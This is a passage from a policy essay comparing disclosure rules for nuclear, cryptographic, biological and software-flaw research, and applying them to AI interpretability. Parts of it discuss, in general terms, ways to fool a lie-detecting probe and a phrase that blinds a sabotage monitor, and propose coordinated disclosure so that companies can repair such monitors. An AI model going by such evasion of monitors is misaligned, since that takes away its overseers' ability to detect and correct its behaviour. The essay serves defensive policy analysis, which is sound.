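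The board then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In March 2012 it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the data would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought an attacker could use Fouchier's data immediately, and doubted that the data would add much to existing surveillance. Both groups wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them. The Scientist reported that the government accepted the board's advice in April.

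The reviewers were not fully independent. NIH had paid for the research, managed the board and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a member who favoured publication, admitted the risk of offending NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience.

Since then, US policy has concentrated on experiments more than on manuscripts. In 2024 the government combined its separate rules for dual-use research and for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Institutions had prepared for the new policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025), but they took more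 than 14 months.

A policy the United States Government (2026) adopted on 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Applicants for federal funding must state in writing whether their research fits the definition. If it might, their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single independent body advises the funder, normally within 90 days. Researchers must keep checking this as they work. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, researchers or their institution can lose federal funding for up to five years.

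Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects that might fall under the ban paused until NIH sets its own requirements. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because the policy replaces a list of agents with a judgement about risk. A list is easier to apply but can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

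The policy leaves publication largely alone, though it suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says the policy is not intended to impede publishing. The policy also doesn't bind laboratories that receive no federal money, which is an important gap for anyone who sees it as a model for AI companies.

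### A deadline for software flaws

People who find a flaw in a program usually know who can fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell that developer first and the public after a set time. Project Zero, a Google team that has searched for serious flaws in many companies' software since 2014, sets the best-known deadline. It gives developers 90 days to release a patch (a corrected version of the program). If they meet the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. It first tried this extra period in 2021, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer gets only seven days, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*.

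The deadline works because a company that ignores a private warning knows the details will become public without its consent. Willis (2020) of Project Zero reported that developers fixed 97.7% of the flaws within 90 days.

A patch can take much longer to reach users. Suppose a phone maker builds its phones with another developer's code for opening images, and that code has a flaw. The developer may fix it in 20 days, but the phones remain vulnerable until the phone maker learns of the fix and sends out an update. CyberScoop reports that Willis named this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero reveals within about a week that it has found a flaw. Project Zero names the developer and the product and gives the report date and the deadline, but it withholds technical details and working examples of an attack, according to iTnews' *Google's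 Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

Google Project Zero (2025) lists the reported flaws on a public page, with a separate page for 2026. The phone maker in the example can now ask for the fix before the details come out. But attackers also learn which product to examine, and an early notice may embarrass one of Google's competitors. Schneier (2025) reacted with "mixed feelings" in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

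Google applies the same trial to flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI system that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind. A fixed deadline could become a problem if AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. A small team that fixes two flaws a week would fix about 26 in 90 days. If an AI system reported 60 on the same day, the team would still have 34 unfixed when the details became public. It would need more help, possibly from AI that writes patches, or a longer deadline for the less serious flaws.

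### The rules compared

The table describes US rules for the first three fields and Project Zero's policy for software.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Risky biology | Software flaws | AI interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Information about weapons or the material for them | Nothing for papers; non-standard methods in published code require notice | An experiment that could make a biological agent more dangerous | Any flaw that affects security | Each company's own criteria, mostly unpublished |
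| Who decides | Government | Author | Funder, after advice from the institution and an independent body; journals decide on papers | Finder | Author or employer |
| Default | Secret | Publish | Publish, but don't do the banned experiments | Publish after a delay | Publish, often after internal review |
| Time limit | None | None | About 90 days for the independent body's advice | 90 days, plus 30 for installing the patch | No common limit |
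| Who may see withheld work | People with clearance who need it | Nobody by rule | No general system | The developer | Colleagues, and sometimes outside evaluators |
| Enforcement | Criminal law | Export law, for the exceptions | Loss of federal funding | The finder publishes on time | Employment contracts |
| Whether a fix exists | No | Usually, by changing the cipher | Sometimes, such as a vaccine | Usually | For a flaw in a monitor, probably; for a more efficient design, no |

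Interpretability has no field-wide rule on publication, so the last column describes habits and company policies. It is most like cryptography in that authors and employers decide what to publish, but a withheld result in AI is usually worth money to the organisation that withholds it.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments may not apply to AI, because software flaws are unusually easy to fix.

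Publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. The attackers who benefit most are therefore good enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on what researchers release. A scientific idea mainly helps skilled groups, working code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

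The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they already had the knowledge and can apply it. Somebody has to look for a defence, an effective one has to exist, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Software often meets all these conditions, with a patch written and installed within weeks. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, but the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear engineering, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anybody build better shelters.

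Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. One of their reasons is that AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and a system that checked calls for fakes might require mass surveillance. Attackers can also use detectors to avoid detection. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector. The articles that got through were harder to recognise, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

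The framework is useful for interpretability if "attackers" includes anyone who would speed up dangerous capabilities and "defenders" means people trying to make AI safe. With those definitions, it leads to very different conclusions about two hypothetical findings.

| Question | A way to fool a probe that detects lies | A new layer that halves training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Would those who could do harm find it anyway? | Some would, if they studied the probe | Often, because many companies look for savings |
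| Could they use it? | Yes, if they could train the model or control its input | Yes, if they had enough chips and engineers |
| Is there a defence? | Probably, such as a new probe or a second kind of check | No |
| How hard is it to adopt the defence? | Fairly easy, because few companies run such monitors | There is nothing to adopt |

The probe's weakness resembles a software flaw, and telling the companies that use the probe before the public learns of it would give them time to respond. Delaying publication of the new layer would only postpone the harm. This agrees with Hobbhahn's comparison of interpretability with biosecurity, in which a tool gives defenders an advantage only if it protects people without first creating something dangerous.

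### Why an efficient architecture has no patch

The closest equivalent to a patch for a more efficient architecture would be a tighter limit on computing. Suppose companies may use 15% of their computing for capabilities research, as in the November proposal, and a new layer lets them get the same results with half as much. The permitted 15% would then achieve what used to require 30%. A regulator could restore the limit's original effect by lowering it to 7.5%, but only if it knew about the layer and could act against companies that had already planned their research. The regulator would then be like the software developer in coordinated disclosure, who hears of a problem first and can act on it.

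The people who would use the layer also differ from those whom the other fields worry about. They work for competing companies, which break no law by adopting a better design and may employ the researcher who discovered it. The threat of prosecution can't deter these companies, and limiting access to trusted readers who have never harmed anyone would exclude very few of their engineers. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on deliberate misuse, but suggest that their framework could also apply to careless use. They do not address the wider dangers of a technology's spread, such as military instability, which are closer to what worries people who want to keep interpretability research private.

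Competition also makes the question of rediscovery harder. The publishing rule discussed earlier treats publication as less harmful if somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and instead ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Suppose ten groups are each about a month from the same discovery. It would bring two months of safety progress, and there is a 50% chance that somebody would use it to speed up capabilities by 12 months. Each group counts only one month of that speedup, because another group would publish a month later anyway. If k is 3, each group calculates a harm of 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is less than the benefit of 2, and publishes. If all ten held back and nobody else were close, they would avoid a harm of 3 × 0.5 × 12 = 18.

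By their own estimates, all ten groups would be better off agreeing to hold back, but one refusal would undo the agreement. Szilard's plan failed for this reason. If one of the groups is a company that wants to sell a faster model, the others have good reason to expect it to refuse. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice therefore suits discoveries that only safety researchers are likely to make. It fits attention sinks poorly, because commercially minded researchers were finding the same facts at about the same time.

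### What AI laboratories could borrow

Coordinated disclosure would transfer best, as long as laboratories used it for flaws in safety tools. If an outside researcher found that a short phrase stops a company's monitor from detecting sabotage, the company could have 90 days to repair the monitor before she published the phrase. Every company that runs monitors would need to name a contact for such reports and promise not to cut off researchers who follow the procedure. Researchers would also need a way to warn several companies at once, because one weakness may affect similar monitors. A repair that takes longer than 90 days could justify an extension, but the company should have to ask for it.

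The compromise described earlier, publishing how to build detectors but keeping particular detectors secret, would follow the cryptographers' rule that only the key needs to be secret. But cryptographers can replace a leaked key in seconds, whereas a company would have to train and test a new detector to replace a leaked one.

Outsiders can't tell how many papers AI companies withhold. Following the example of Project Zero's early notices, a company could announce each year how many interpretability results it had held back because they might speed up capabilities, and how many for commercial reasons. It should describe the results less precisely than Project Zero's notices, which name the product. Competitors who learned only that a kind of attention that takes less compute exists would know where to look, much as physicists learned from Joliot's paper that a chain reaction was worth pursuing.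 An evaluator with access to the company's files would have to check the numbers, since the company could otherwise label a trade secret as a safety risk.

AI laboratories could adopt biology's practice of reviewing a project before it starts and again as it develops. Reviewers saw the H5N1 papers only when the experiments were complete and both teams wanted credit for them. Early review of interpretability research would often miss the danger, because nobody can reliably predict which study will inspire a new architecture, so repeated checks would work better. The test in the 2026 biology policy is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes highly unlikely results. An AI laboratory could apply the same test to large efficiency gains if it first decided how large a gain has to be to count. The reviewers should include people who build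 models, since McMillan and Abelson show how easily specialists overlook the use of their own result. The reviewers' pay and promotion should not depend on the project's success.

Researchers would accept delays more readily if they kept the credit. Breit planned to print the original date on every withheld paper, and Szilard thought young physicists who gave up publications should receive extra pay. Today a researcher can establish the date herself by running her paper through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishing only the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but when she releases the paper years later, anyone can run it through the same function and confirm that she had written it by the date she published the code. Universities and companies would still have to count such papers when they hire and promote people, perhaps after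 a confidential reading by a senior colleague.

The flu researchers and the government disliked the NSABB's plan to share withheld results with a limited group, and the board learned that nobody could set up such a system quickly. It still called for a lasting one in 2012, but the 2026 policy does not create one. AI laboratories would find this easier in some ways because there are few of them and their results do not depend on virus samples from other countries. They would still need lawyers to check that sharing research among competitors doesn't break competition law or export rules, and they would have to decide who qualifies before anyone has a result to share. Foreign researchers and people without a well-known employer would be the most likely to lose access, as they would have been with the flu data.

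The nuclear model of secrecy by law would be the hardest to adopt and the most harmful if it went wrong. A government would have to define in advance which knowledge about neural networks is dangerous, although the same study of attention heads can lead to a safety monitor or to a smaller cache that lets a model run in less memory. A definition wide enough to cover both would put much of ordinary computer science under government control. Nuclear secrecy is also helped by the fact that an outsider with a complete weapon design still needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain, whereas an engineer who learns of a better layer can test it on a small model the same day.
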